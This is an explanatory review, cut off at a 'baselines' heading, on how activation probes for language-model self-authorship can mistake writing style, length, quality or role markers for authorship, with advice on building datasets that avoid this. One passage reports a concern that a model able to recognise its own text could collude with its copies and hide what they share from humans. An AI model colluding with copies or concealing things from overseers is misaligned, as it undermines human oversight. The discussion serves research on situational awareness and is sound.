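# Telling authorship apart from writing style in language-model probes

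## What an authorship probe reads, and how style can stand in for authorship

An authorship probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts who wrote the text the model is reading. Usually it predicts only whether the writer was that model or someone else. Such probes often work very well. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small open models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, then trained a classifier on each model's activations to separate those summaries from human-written ones. The classifiers scored between 98.6 and 100, where guessing gives 50, even when the model read a summary without the prompt that had led to it.

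The classifier's score fits two explanations. Each model may carry some internal mark for its own writing, or the classifier may have picked up differences in phrasing between machine summaries and BBC summaries.

Later work mostly starts from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which found that OpenAI's GPT-4 could pick out its own news summaries from those of humans and two other models with 73.5 percent accuracy. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models on longer texts and found almost no such ability. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "authorship" to mean several different things.

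### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through several dozen layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Attention lets the computation at one position use information from earlier positions but not later ones, so the activation at the last token can carry information about the whole text.

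A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights so that the sum is high for one class of text and low for the other. The weights, scaled to length one, form a direction in activation space, and an activation's position along that direction is its score. Researchers read the score as the strength of some feature. A cruder way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation of one class from the average of the other.

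A toy model has activations with only two numbers. It reads three texts it wrote, with activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 1), and three by other writers, with activations (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, −1). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), its own texts score 2.6, 2.8 and 1.4, and the others score 0.6, 1.6 and −0.2, so the direction is a decent authorship probe. But if the first number rises with a text's length and the second with its formality, the same direction, with the same scores, is also a blend of length and formality.

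Two measures describe how well a score separates two classes. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of all pairs, one text from each class, in which the self-written text scores higher. The toy example has nine pairs and gets one wrong, 1.4 against 1.6, so its AUC is 8/9 or 0.89. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the scores run backwards. The other measure, d-prime, comes from signal detection theory in psychology and expresses the gap between the two classes in units of the spread within a class. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, computes it from the AUC:

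d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Chance performance gives a d-prime of 0, the toy example gives about 1.7, and an AUC of 0.92 gives about 2. With a finite number of texts, this version of d-prime has a maximum (3.73 for 119 pairs, for example), so very high values need careful interpretation.

### Generator, stated source, attribution

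The generator of a text is the system that produced its tokens, whether or not anything in the text or its context reveals which system that was. Panickssery and colleagues define self-recognition in these terms, as the ability to distinguish one's own outputs from those of others. They use "self" only in an empirical sense, to mean that the same underlying model generated the text and now judges it, without implying anything about whether the model has a notion of itself.

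The stated source is the author that the context names. Chat systems mark each message as coming from the user, the assistant (the model's own role) or the system, which carries the operator's instructions. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in each of the three roles, and the model need not have written it. They justify this by arguing that a deployed model works with the source the conversation assigns, because the context is its record of what it wrote.

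Attribution is the author the model names when asked. Bai and colleagues gave each of their ten models a text and a list of all ten, and asked which had written it. The answers were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, and guessing would give 10 percent. On the 500-word texts, 97.7 percent of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40 percent of the texts. When asked simply whether they had written a text, several models almost never answered yes, while GLM answered yes for nearly half of the texts.

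A text's generator, its stated source and the model's attribution can differ in practice. In pilot work by Laubrock, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged German chat messages, some of which they had written. Neither called more than 14 percent of its own messages AI-written, so both attributed most of their own messages to humans. Panickssery and colleagues put source labels on pairs of summaries and then swapped them. On one of their two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labeled with their own name, so the stated source affected their preference more than the generator did. On the other dataset, and with Llama 2, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

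Most authorship probes use the text's generator as their label. Claims about self-awareness usually concern the model's own attribution of a text, or an internal state that would support it. Supporting such a claim with a probe result takes extra evidence, because a probe can find a pattern in the activations that plays no part in the model's answers.

### Style and persona

Style here means measurable properties of how a text reads, such as length, word choice, punctuation, tone and layout. A program can compute most of them from the text alone.

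A persona is the character a model writes as. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, leaves it able to continue text in many voices. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions, and makes one persona, the Assistant, the default. G. and Lindsey (2026) argue in *From Simulation to Enaction* that the model's relationship to the Assistant becomes closer than a simulator's to one of its characters, because post-training usually trains the model on the Assistant's outputs alone. They contrast this with the common view that the model is a simulator with no particular identity, and that post-training only selects the Assistant from the characters it can simulate.

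Style is a property of the text, while persona is part of the process that produced it. The same persona can write in different styles, as when the Assistant writes a limerick or a legal memo, and two personas can share a style. A persona also affects the text in ways few people would call style, such as the opinions it offers or the topics it tends to raise.

The persona is also distinct from the model. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) has one model write as various characters and then judge the texts in character. The probability that it claimed authorship was 0.97 when it played the pirate and read the dragon's text, but 0.30 when it played the dragon and read the pirate's. The same model wrote both texts, so the gap cannot be explained by which model wrote them.

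### A text with no record of its origin

Suppose a researcher pastes texts into one fixed prompt, with no byline and no role marker that differs between authors. Write A for the author, T for the tokens of the text, C for the surrounding prompt and H for the activation at some layer and position. A model reading a text applies a fixed function to its input:

H = f(C, T)

C is the same for every text, so the author can make a difference to H only by making a difference to T. The causal chain is author → text → activation. In the language of probability, H and A are independent given T:

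P(H | T, A) = P(H | T)

If a journalist and a model write the same summary word for word, the two copies produce the same activations, so no probe can tell which one the model wrote.

By the data-processing inequality, the activations also cannot hold more information about the author than the text does. An ideal classifier given only the text would therefore do at least as well as any probe. Real text classifiers fall short of that ideal, so a probe may well beat one of them. This would show that the model has extracted something useful from the text, but not that it has some other access to the author.

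Style is a mediator between author and activation, because the author shapes the style and the style affects the activation. A confounder would be a separate cause of both author and activation. Controlling for style therefore also removes part of the author's own effect. Real datasets usually contain some confounding as well. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, noticed that their model's texts were longer than the human ones in three of four datasets, and that the model used length as a cue. Some of the difference in length may be the model's habit, but some surely comes from the format that the newspapers required of their human writers.

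When a text has no record of its origin, a probe can only read traces in the text. It is still unclear which traces it reads and whether the model treats them as signs of its own authorship.

Laubrock has unusually clear evidence about which traces in a text these probes read. The study used three sets of German texts (short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries), each with human originals and AI counterparts from GPT or Claude models. The probes ran on different models, from the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Apertus families. None of these had written any of the texts, so the probes evidently didn't need a model's own writing to score well. They reached a median d-prime of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the news and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well or better, with a d-prime of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the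 other two sets. Even a probe on the average input embedding, which represents the words before any layer processes them, reached a d-prime of 1.48 on the chats.

The traces also depended on the kind of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper segments to the chats, the probes for the two Gemma models tended to score human text as more AI-like than AI text, with a median d-prime of −0.46. A direction that reverses in this way is hard to describe as a general representation of AI authorship, let alone of self-authorship.

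Outside measurements of style cannot capture how probable a text is under the model itself. This probability still falls within the argument, because it depends only on the tokens and the model's fixed weights. Ardoin and colleagues compared their classifier with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. With the original prompt in view, perplexity alone separated the model's summaries from human ones almost perfectly, scoring 97 to 99.7 on their scale. Without the prompt, it fell to roughly chance for the three Llama models and to 32 for Ministral, under which the human summaries were mostly more predictable than the model's own. The activation classifier stayed above 98 throughout, so without the prompt it was using something other than predictability, and phrasing is the obvious candidate. The classifier also carried over from one news domain to another, which Ardoin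 and colleagues take as evidence that subject matter does not drive it. That seems right, but a general difference between machine prose and BBC prose would carry over just as well.

Laubrock's comparison of probes with answers gives little reason to think that a model treats the traces as marks of AI writing, let alone of its own. A probe could find information in the chats that separated AI messages from human ones. But after post-training, Gemma 3 12B's answers had a d-prime of −0.81, meaning they leaned further towards "AI" for the human messages than for the AI ones. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and low readability as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this corpus relied more heavily on verbs.

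### When the context does carry a record

All this changes if the prompt C varies with the author. A second path then runs from author to prompt to activation, bypassing the wording of the text.

Li and colleagues kept a message's wording identical and changed only its role marker, and 13 of their 25 models represented the message differently when it appeared in the model's own turn. Style cannot explain this difference because the wording was the same, so the difference reflects the stated source. Role markers can therefore confound an authorship probe. If the self-written texts are all in assistant turns and the others are all in user turns, a probe can score perfectly by using only the marker.

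The model's earlier computation can also serve as a record. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models, given an open-ended prompt, largely determine the topic of their reply before producing its first token. If an experimenter then inserts an opening on another topic, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions rises, meaning that probability is spread more evenly over possible tokens. This suggests that the states computed over the prompt hold something like an intention, which the model can compare with the text that follows.

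H = f(C, T) still strictly holds in this case. If an experimenter inserts the same tokens the model would have sampled, the activations are the same, unless someone altered the activations during generation and kept the stored results. But more kinds of traces are now possible. A sentence about otters with no distinctive style can still stand out as foreign if the model was about to write about lighthouses.

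In the same work, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers that it and four other post-trained models had written to 20 prompts. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, including one with no role markers. The base model, before post-training, showed almost no gap. When all five models read one another's answers, each had its lowest entropy on its own. All five are assistants, so a shared assistant style can't explain this result. It is good evidence that a model's text carries traces that set it apart for that model, at least in large models. The effect was nearly absent at around 2 billion parameters.

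### The shared assistant register

Many authorship probes don't make that comparison, because their "other" class consists of human text. The two classes can therefore differ in any trait that post-trained assistants share.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured how much the style of model writing differs from that of human writing. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, asked for a continuation in the same style, and compared the result with the human continuation on 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") at two to five times the human rate, and nouns built from verbs or adjectives at one and a half to two times the human rate. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates,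 which suggests that post-training causes the difference. GPT-4o also used the word "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers did, and Llama 3 70B Instruct used it 24 times as often. A classifier using the 66 features mistook 4.2 percent of the machine texts for human ones.

Linguists use "register" for a variety of language that belongs to a social role or setting, so "assistant register" is a fair name for this one. Researchers disagree about how far it extends. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, have since split that similarity into 25 measures across 18 models. Their index is 1 when answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 when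 they differ as much as randomly paired answers.

| Property of the answers | Similarity between models |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (text embeddings) | 0.91 |
| Emotional profile | 0.80 |
| Mix of parts of speech | 0.72 |
| Length | 0.43 |
| Use of headers | 0.24 |
| Opening formula | 0.12 |
| Closing formula | 0.10 |

Different models' answers are alike in meaning, grammar and mood, but differ in how they open, close and are laid out. Between 2024 and 2026 the models grew less alike on many of the measures, while each model's own answers became more repetitive. Other work also finds that the register is far from uniform. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a text classifier that distinguishes ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with high accuracy. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models fall into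 distinct clusters. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares machine continuations with English and Czech corpora and concludes that there is no single "AI language".

A little algebra shows why a shared register is still a problem for the contrast with human text. Suppose that human texts have the average activation m. Suppose also that assistant texts add a common shift r for the register, and that each model adds a shift of its own, s for the model under study and o for some other assistant. Real activations won't add up so neatly, but the sketch is good enough here. The averages then differ as follows:

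- own text minus human text: (m + r + s) − m = r + s
- own text minus the other assistant's text: (m + r + s) − (m + r + o) = s − o

The assistant register cancels when the comparison is between assistants, but not when it is with humans. In the comparison with humans, if r is much larger than s, the "self" direction mostly represents the assistant register, and a probe along it will also give high scores to text from other companies' models.

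Published accuracies mostly follow this pattern. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a classifier on the final-layer activations of a Qwen model. It separated Qwen's text from human text with 99.5 percent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 65.7 percent against Llama and 73.5 percent against DeepSeek. It was 94.3 percent against ChatGPT, so some assistants are evidently much harder to tell apart than others. Accuracy drops similarly when models are asked to recognise their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 could tell its own summaries from human ones but not from other models'. Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to equal length and found that Llama 3 could still tell its own writing from human writing, but mostly could not tell it from other assistants' writing.

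Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to what assistants share through RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard stage of post-training). When they later extracted a "self-recognition" vector from Llama 3, they used human text as the contrast. That choice is understandable, since the signal is strongest there, but it leaves all of r in the contrast.

### What depends on the difference

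Ackerman and Panickssery distinguish "true" self-recognition, which requires knowledge of one's own writing style, from discriminability, the ability to notice that two sets of texts differ or that one is more human-like. A probe can tell a model's own text from human text through discriminability alone.

Developers now routinely use language models to grade the output of other models, and these judges tend to show self-preference, rating their own answers above others that human readers consider equally good. If a judge favors its own text because it recognizes it, switching to a judge from another company should remove the bias. If it only favors the assistant register, the replacement will probably do the same, and human writing will continue to score lower. Panickssery and colleagues have some evidence that self-recognition is involved. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better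 or worse at recognizing their own text, and self-preference rose and fell roughly in line with that ability. The competing texts came from other models as well as humans, so a general preference for assistant prose would not easily explain the result.

The distinction also matters for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Ackerman and Panickssery worry that a model able to recognise itself could collude with its copies and hide from humans what it shares with them. A model that only detects the assistant register would confuse its copies with other assistant models. That might also be a risk, but a different one that needs different tests. Benchmarks don't always separate the two abilities. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts self-recognition as a component of self-awareness and defines it as recognising one's own traces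 without contextual memory. In its task, a model sees an original text and a continuation and must say which it more likely wrote. A model could do well just by knowing that it is an AI and roughly how AIs write.

Generic knowledge of this kind can be mistaken for self-knowledge in other areas too. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, showed twelve models the questions from various behavioural tests and asked them to predict how often they would do things like cave to pushback or lie under pressure. The models' predictions about themselves correlated with their measured behaviour at 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with that behaviour at 0.28, and for each model, averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave a correlation of 0.35.

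## Choosing texts in which author and style vary separately

The best protection against mistaking style for authorship is a set of texts in which knowing the style is no help in guessing the author. Suppose a researcher collects 200 texts, 100 by the model under study and 100 by someone else. Some have headings and bullet points and some are plain prose. The counts here are invented:

| | Formatted | Plain |
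|---|---|---|
| Model under study | 80 | 20 |
| Other author | 20 | 80 |

A rule that knows nothing about authors could label every formatted text as the model's own. It would be right about 80 of the model's texts and 80 of the other author's, so its accuracy is 160/200, or 80 percent. If each author kept strictly to one style, the counts would be 100, 0, 0 and 100, and the same rule would score 100 percent. With 50 texts in every cell it would score 50 percent, the same as guessing. For tables of this symmetric kind, where φ is the correlation between author and style,

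accuracy of the style-only rule = (1 + φ)/2

In the table φ is 0.6. A moderate correlation is therefore enough to produce a respectable-looking probe.

The combinations of author and style needn't have equal numbers of texts, as long as both authors use the styles in the same proportions. Suppose each author wrote 80 formatted texts and 20 plain ones. A rule that attributes formatted texts to the model and plain texts to the other author would be right about 80 of the model's texts and 20 of the other author's, which is 50 percent overall.

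The 40 texts in the unusual cells (plain texts by the model, formatted texts by the other author) are the most informative in the table, because the style-only rule gets all of them wrong and a probe that tracked the author would get them right. Accuracy should therefore be reported for each cell as well as overall. When author and style are perfectly correlated, these cells are empty, and no statistical correction can make up for the missing texts.

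In a crossed design, each author writes in both styles, so the texts cover all four combinations of author and style. The researcher can also run a stricter test by training the probe on formatted texts and testing it on plain ones. Formatting is then constant within each set, so the probe can't use it to tell the authors apart.

### Prompts, splits and comparison authors

All authors should respond to the same prompts, because otherwise the probe can identify the author from the topic. In a crossed design, each author answers each prompt once in each style, following an instruction such as "plain text only". The context in which the model later reads the text must not include that instruction, because otherwise the probe can detect the instruction instead of features of the text.

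Human texts usually exist already, so the researcher has to give the models the task that the human had. *A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) used a collection built in roughly this way, in which language models continued the first 30 words of news articles, reviews, stories and other human texts.

Texts that answer the same prompt or derive from the same source should all go on the same side of the training-test split. Bai and colleagues, for example, used 20 prompts to get 100 texts from each model, or about five per prompt. This was harmless in their study because they trained nothing. But if someone trained a probe on such a corpus with a random split, answers to the same prompt would appear on both sides, and the probe could succeed by memorizing what each model tends to say about that topic.

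With only one text per author per prompt, a random split can instead push a probe's accuracy below chance. If a test text's counterpart is in the training set, it has the other label, so a probe that has memorized topics tends to give the wrong answer. Keeping all texts from the same prompt on one side of the split removes both problems. Uncertainty should also be estimated by resampling whole prompts, since 1,000 texts on 20 topics vary much less than 1,000 texts on separate topics would.

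The comparison authors should include other assistants as well as humans. If a test set contains 100 texts by the model under study, 50 by humans and 50 by another assistant, a probe that detects only the assistant register will label all 150 assistant texts as the model's own and all 50 human texts as someone else's. Its accuracy will be 75 percent, even though it can't tell the model from the other assistant. Separate results for each comparison author would show this, because the probe would score 100 percent on the human texts and 0 percent on the other assistant's.

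Text from closely related models is the hardest to tell apart from the model's own. The text classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* was 97.1 percent accurate at telling apart assistants from five companies (chance is 20 percent), but only 59.8 percent accurate on four sizes of the same Qwen model (chance is 25 percent).

Keeping at least one assistant out of training also helps. When the same researchers left out Grok, their classifier assigned 82.8 percent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A classifier has to assign unfamiliar text to one of the classes it was trained on, so a "self" probe may well label an unfamiliar assistant's text as "self".

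### Length and visible layout

Length is the easiest cue to overlook, and Llama 3 has already been caught using it. The fullest account of how far it can mislead comes from computer code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had five commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast) solve problems from three Python benchmarks, and seven more models solve the problems from one of them, MBPP. They then set four tasks, without any training or examples:

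- say whether a single solution is one's own
- pick one's own solution from a pair
- say which of two solutions a named model wrote
- say which of two solutions is better, with no mention of authors

The study measured balanced accuracy on single solutions, only a third of which were the model's own. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of its own solutions that a model accepts as its own and the share of other models' solutions that it rejects, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. Scores ranged from 49.4 to 58.2 percent across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and only two, both for Grok, differed significantly from chance after correction for multiple tests. In the best case, Grok accepted 89 percent of its own solutions and 72 percent of the others.

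Raw accuracy ranged much more widely, from 38 to 67 percent, but this mostly reflected how often each model answered yes. GPT-5 did not answer yes on any of 1,668 items, and its raw accuracy was still 61 to 66 percent.

Solution length largely explains why accuracy varied in the pairwise tests. Claude Haiku picked its own solution 83.9 percent of the time against DeepSeek, but 31.5 percent against GPT-5. DeepSeek scored about 30 percent against every opponent. Across the 14 combinations of judge and opponent, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the judge's own solution was the longer one. In 12 of the 14, the judge chose the longer solution on 59 to 87 percent of items. Models that write long code therefore appeared to recognize their own work, while DeepSeek, which writes short code, appeared to mistake other models' work for its own.

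GPT-5's best result was 81.9 percent, against Grok, but always choosing the longer solution scored 97.5 percent on the same pairs.

In a test of attribution to a named model, GPT-5.3-Codex had to identify the code by Claude Opus 4.6 in pairs with code by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It was right only 7.8 percent of the time, far below chance, so it must have been able to tell the two styles apart. Opus almost never wrote docstrings (descriptions placed inside a function), while its smaller relative Claude Haiku nearly always did. GPT-5.3-Codex attributed the documented code to Claude, which would have been a sensible guess for Haiku. A result far below chance is thus evidence of a strong style cue linked to the wrong model, and averaging it with results above chance would hide this.

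Barkhordar and Thapa then normalized the code with a program that removed docstrings, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes), gave local variables neutral names, and standardized the layout. The normalized code passed the same tests as before. When they repeated twelve of the pairwise and named-model tests, ten of the results now fell between 43.6 and 57.8 percent, none distinguishable from chance after correction. In the other two, the judge still tended to choose the longer solution, which was usually by the wrong author.

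The researchers also trained a simple classifier on short sequences of characters and gave it the same choice between two solutions. They repeated four self-recognition tests, all involving GPT-5, and the table compares the classifier with the models on those tests.

| Judge and opponent | Judge, original | Judge, normalized | Classifier, original | Classifier, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 45.2% | 99.2% | 93.9% |
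| Claude Haiku against GPT-5 | 31.5% | 35.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Gemini against GPT-5 | 50.0% | 45.3% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek against GPT-5 | 30.5% | 56.5% | 98.3% | 93.1% |

On pairs without GPT-5, the classifier lost more accuracy and scored 58 to 83 percent on normalized code. This was still above chance, so normalization had removed the cues the models were using to recognize their own work without making the code anonymous. A probe is also a trained classifier, so it may still find plenty of style in a dataset on which models can no longer recognize their own work.

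GPT-5 fell to 45.2 percent even though its normalized solutions were still longer than Grok's in about 85 percent of pairs. It had probably been relying on the documentation that made its code long, not on length itself. The experiment can't settle this because normalization removed all the cues together, so removing one at a time would be better.

In the fourth task, Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's 75.2 percent of the time, while the other two judges chose Haiku's code about 64 percent of the time on the same items. This self-preference also disappeared on normalized code.

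Most of the study's judges were small or fast models, the solutions averaged 7 to 20 lines, and the repeated tests could have missed real effects of up to 14 percentage points. Despite these limits, the study suggests several practices for building a dataset. Prompts should specify length and layout, because otherwise each model follows its own defaults. The prompts for two of the benchmarks asked for comments or docstrings, which made the models' styles more alike, while the MBPP prompt allowed comments but didn't request them. The researcher should then select or trim texts until the lengths match, cutting every author's texts in the same way, and check that always choosing the longer text scores about 50 percent.

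Two further checks are whether the order of names in the prompt reveals the answer and whether any pairs of texts are identical. In an early version of the named-model task, the prompt happened to list the two authors in the same order as their solutions, and eight of ten runs scored 86 to 99 percent. In some match-ups, normalization made a quarter to a third of the pairs identical. Barkhordar and Thapa left these pairs out. Keeping them would have pulled the results towards chance, since identical texts can't be told apart.

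### Quality

Texts of equal length on the same topic can still differ in quality. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on answers to 250 prompts covering summaries, open conversation, sensitive questions and programming. The researchers had the models identify their own texts, shown singly or in pairs, and in separate runs choose the better text instead. They measured each model's general quality by its Elo score on Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by people's votes between pairs of answers.

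Models tended to claim the better text as their own. The gap in Elo score between the judge and the other author explained 23 to 34 percent of the variation in accuracy, after adjusting for differences between judges and kinds of task. When models compared two texts in a user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each 100 points of Elo advantage. Strong models were very accurate against weak ones, while weak models scored below chance against strong ones. Answers to "which is yours?" and "which is better?" were also closely correlated. In pairwise comparisons, how often a model preferred its own text explained 61 to 89 percent of the variation in how often it recognized that text, depending on the kind of task.

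The researchers used their fitted line to estimate accuracy between models with equal Elo scores. For texts in a user's message, the estimate was about 60 percent for pairs and 54 percent for single texts, and 21 of the 23 judges were above chance on pairs. These results are fair evidence that something besides overall quality helps models find their own text. They are weaker evidence that authorship is what helps, because the study didn't control for length or for whether answers were correct.

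Direct matching gave less certain results. When St. Amand and colleagues compared only models within 20 Elo points of each other, some models still did better than chance, but few comparisons remained, and a larger share of them were between models from the same company. An Elo score also averages over many kinds of request, so two models with equal scores may differ a lot in how well they summarize an article.

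They also fine-tuned models to claim particular texts as their own. After GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 positions higher on average than before, among answers from several models. A model can evidently learn to treat another model's writing as its own, so success at this kind of recognition doesn't require special access to itself.

Bai and colleagues had controlled for more of the obvious differences. All ten models answered the same prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays, producing two corpora of 1,000 texts each, one with a target length of 100 words and the other 500. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82.1 percent of the time on the shorter texts and 72.3 percent on the longer ones. Always answering no would have scored 90 percent, since nine texts in ten came from other models.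 Giving the models the list of possible authors made little difference.

Nine of the ten models correctly named their family when asked who they were, so ignorance of their own names can't explain this failure. (GLM said it was Claude half the time.) The written reasoning of four models again suggests that quality affected their answers, as they often associated good writing with GPT, Claude and Gemini. It also shows that a model's knowledge of style can be unreliable. GPT-5 once took the phrase "not merely" as a sign of Claude, but the text was by Gemini, which used the phrase more than any other model.

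A probe could use quality in a similar way if the activations reflect how good an answer is. Where answers can be checked, the researcher can match them on correctness. Barkhordar and Thapa did something like this when they checked that Haiku's preference for its own code was the same on problems where both solutions passed or both failed. For open-ended writing, people or a model unrelated to any of the authors should rate the individual texts. If matching keeps only the weaker author's best work and the stronger author's worst, the texts no longer represent either author, so it is worth reporting how many texts the matching removed.

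### Subject matter hidden in the style labels

A crossed design needs style labels. Researchers often get these labels from a classifier, or train one to check that the styles differ. Like an authorship probe, such a classifier can mistakenly learn the topics of the texts.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured this with English translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different styles. They cut the translations into matching passages and trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, to say which translation a passage came from. They varied how many passages the translations had in common in the training data, using the measure

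α = 1 − I(C; S)/H(S)

C is the identity of the passage and S is the style, here the translation. H(S) is the initial uncertainty about the style, and I(C; S) is how much of it knowing the passage removes. At α = 0, every passage occurs in only one translation, so content alone is enough to identify the translation. At α = 1, every passage occurs in all the translations, so content gives no information about which one a text comes from.

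With two translations, the classifier trained at α = 0 was 94.9 percent accurate on test data of the same kind but only 55.3 percent accurate on data with fully shared content, barely better than guessing. The classifier trained on fully shared content was between 85.9 and 88.6 percent accurate on every kind of test data. The classifier trained at α = 0 had therefore learned much less about style, despite its higher accuracy on its own kind of test data.

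Partial sharing in training only partly solved the problem at α = 0.4, which gave 75.5 percent on fully shared content. Training at α = 0.8 gave 86.7 percent, as good as full sharing.

Liu and colleagues also used the classifiers' internal representations to match passages across translations. For a passage in one translation, they looked for the nearest match in another. This found the same passage more than 70 percent of the time at α = 0 and less than 10 percent at α = 1. Content faded gradually from the representation during training, once it was no longer useful. The study covers one classifier and one rather unusual book, and it treats different passages as wholly different even if they are about similar things. But it makes a good case for having every style cover every topic, including in any texts used only to define the styles.

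Researchers who study human authorship faced this problem earlier. In 2023, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues examined whether a network trained to place texts by the same person close together had learned how people write or only what they write about (*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*).

Wang and colleagues first hid all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the training texts, nearly half the words, and performance fell surprisingly little. Then they left the training texts unchanged and paraphrased the texts to be matched at test time. On Reddit comments, the network's ranking score, which is 1 when the right author always comes first, dropped from 0.263 to 0.026. The score of a model built to represent meaning fell only from 0.043 to 0.026. Together the two tests suggest that the network relied mostly on style. Wang and colleagues said that it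 probably still used some content, and they doubted that anyone could remove all the content from a text and keep its style.

One of their side results shows a limit of crossed designs. They compared versions of the network trained on about 100,000, one million and five million Reddit users. Training on more users made the network better at matching individual authors but worse at sorting texts into broad styles such as poetry, lyrics and social media posts. Broad styles and personal habits are evidently different. A crossed design balances the broad style the researcher chose, but authors' habits of punctuation or phrasing can still differ in every cell.

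### Rewriting the texts

A researcher can have a language model rewrite finished texts in each style instead of asking each author to write in every style. This keeps the content roughly fixed, but it makes the model a second writer of each rewritten text.

Tripto and colleagues took texts by humans and six language models, and had ChatGPT and three other systems paraphrase them up to three times. A classifier trained on the original texts had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.77 on originals. After one paraphrase by ChatGPT, it scored 0.33 if the original author was counted as the right answer. The score was only 6.9 percent lower than on the originals if ChatGPT was counted as the right answer instead. The second and third paraphrases had little further effect. By the researchers' measures, paraphrasing changed the style of the texts much more than the content,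 and made the style more like ChatGPT's.

Tripto and colleagues think that who counts as the author of a paraphrased text should depend on the purpose. For plagiarism or copyright in scientific work, where the ideas matter most, they would keep the original author. For detecting AI text, where the wording matters, they would say heavy paraphrasing changes the author.

A probe meant to detect who generated a text should treat a paraphrase as the paraphraser's work. If the model under study rewrites human texts to make them sound like an assistant, the "human" class consists of the model's own tokens. If a different model rewrites everything, neither class contains text generated by the model under study, and the probe can at best detect who wrote the first draft. That can be reasonable to study, but it is a different question. If rewriting is unavoidable, the dataset should record both the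 original author and the rewriter.

Rewriting also removes less of the authorship signal than the fall from 0.77 to 0.33 suggests. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a smaller OpenAI model paraphrased the answers of five assistants, and a classifier still identified the assistant 91.4 percent of the time. Accuracy was 91.8 percent on Chinese translations and 58.1 percent on one-paragraph summaries. The results probably differ mainly because these classifiers were trained on rewritten text, while the one in *A Ship of Theseus* was trained only on originals. A probe that fails on restyled texts should therefore be trained on them before anyone concludes that the signal is gone.

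Asking for a style in the initial prompt has similar limits. In the same work, text from four open models could be traced to the right model 96.3 percent of the time without style instructions, 93.0 percent when the prompt asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4 percent when it asked for plain text.

For most purposes, the best choice is probably to have each author write from scratch in each style, and then apply the same mechanical edits to all the texts, such as removing markup and standardizing punctuation. Mechanical edits don't add another author's habits, but they only change features that someone has written a rule for.

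Researchers who can train models can also bring two models' styles much closer together by training both on the same text, without rewriting anything the models wrote. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* reports an experiment that further trained base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, where guessing gives 50. The drawback is that the resulting models are no longer the ones people use.

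## Measuring what simple text features already predict

Matching texts on length, topic and quality makes two authors' styles more alike but rarely identical. Barkhordar and Thapa trained a character-based classifier that could still tell models' code apart after normalization. A researcher therefore needs to know how well simpler baselines do on the same texts, with the same labels and training-test split, before interpreting a probe's score.

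### The baselines

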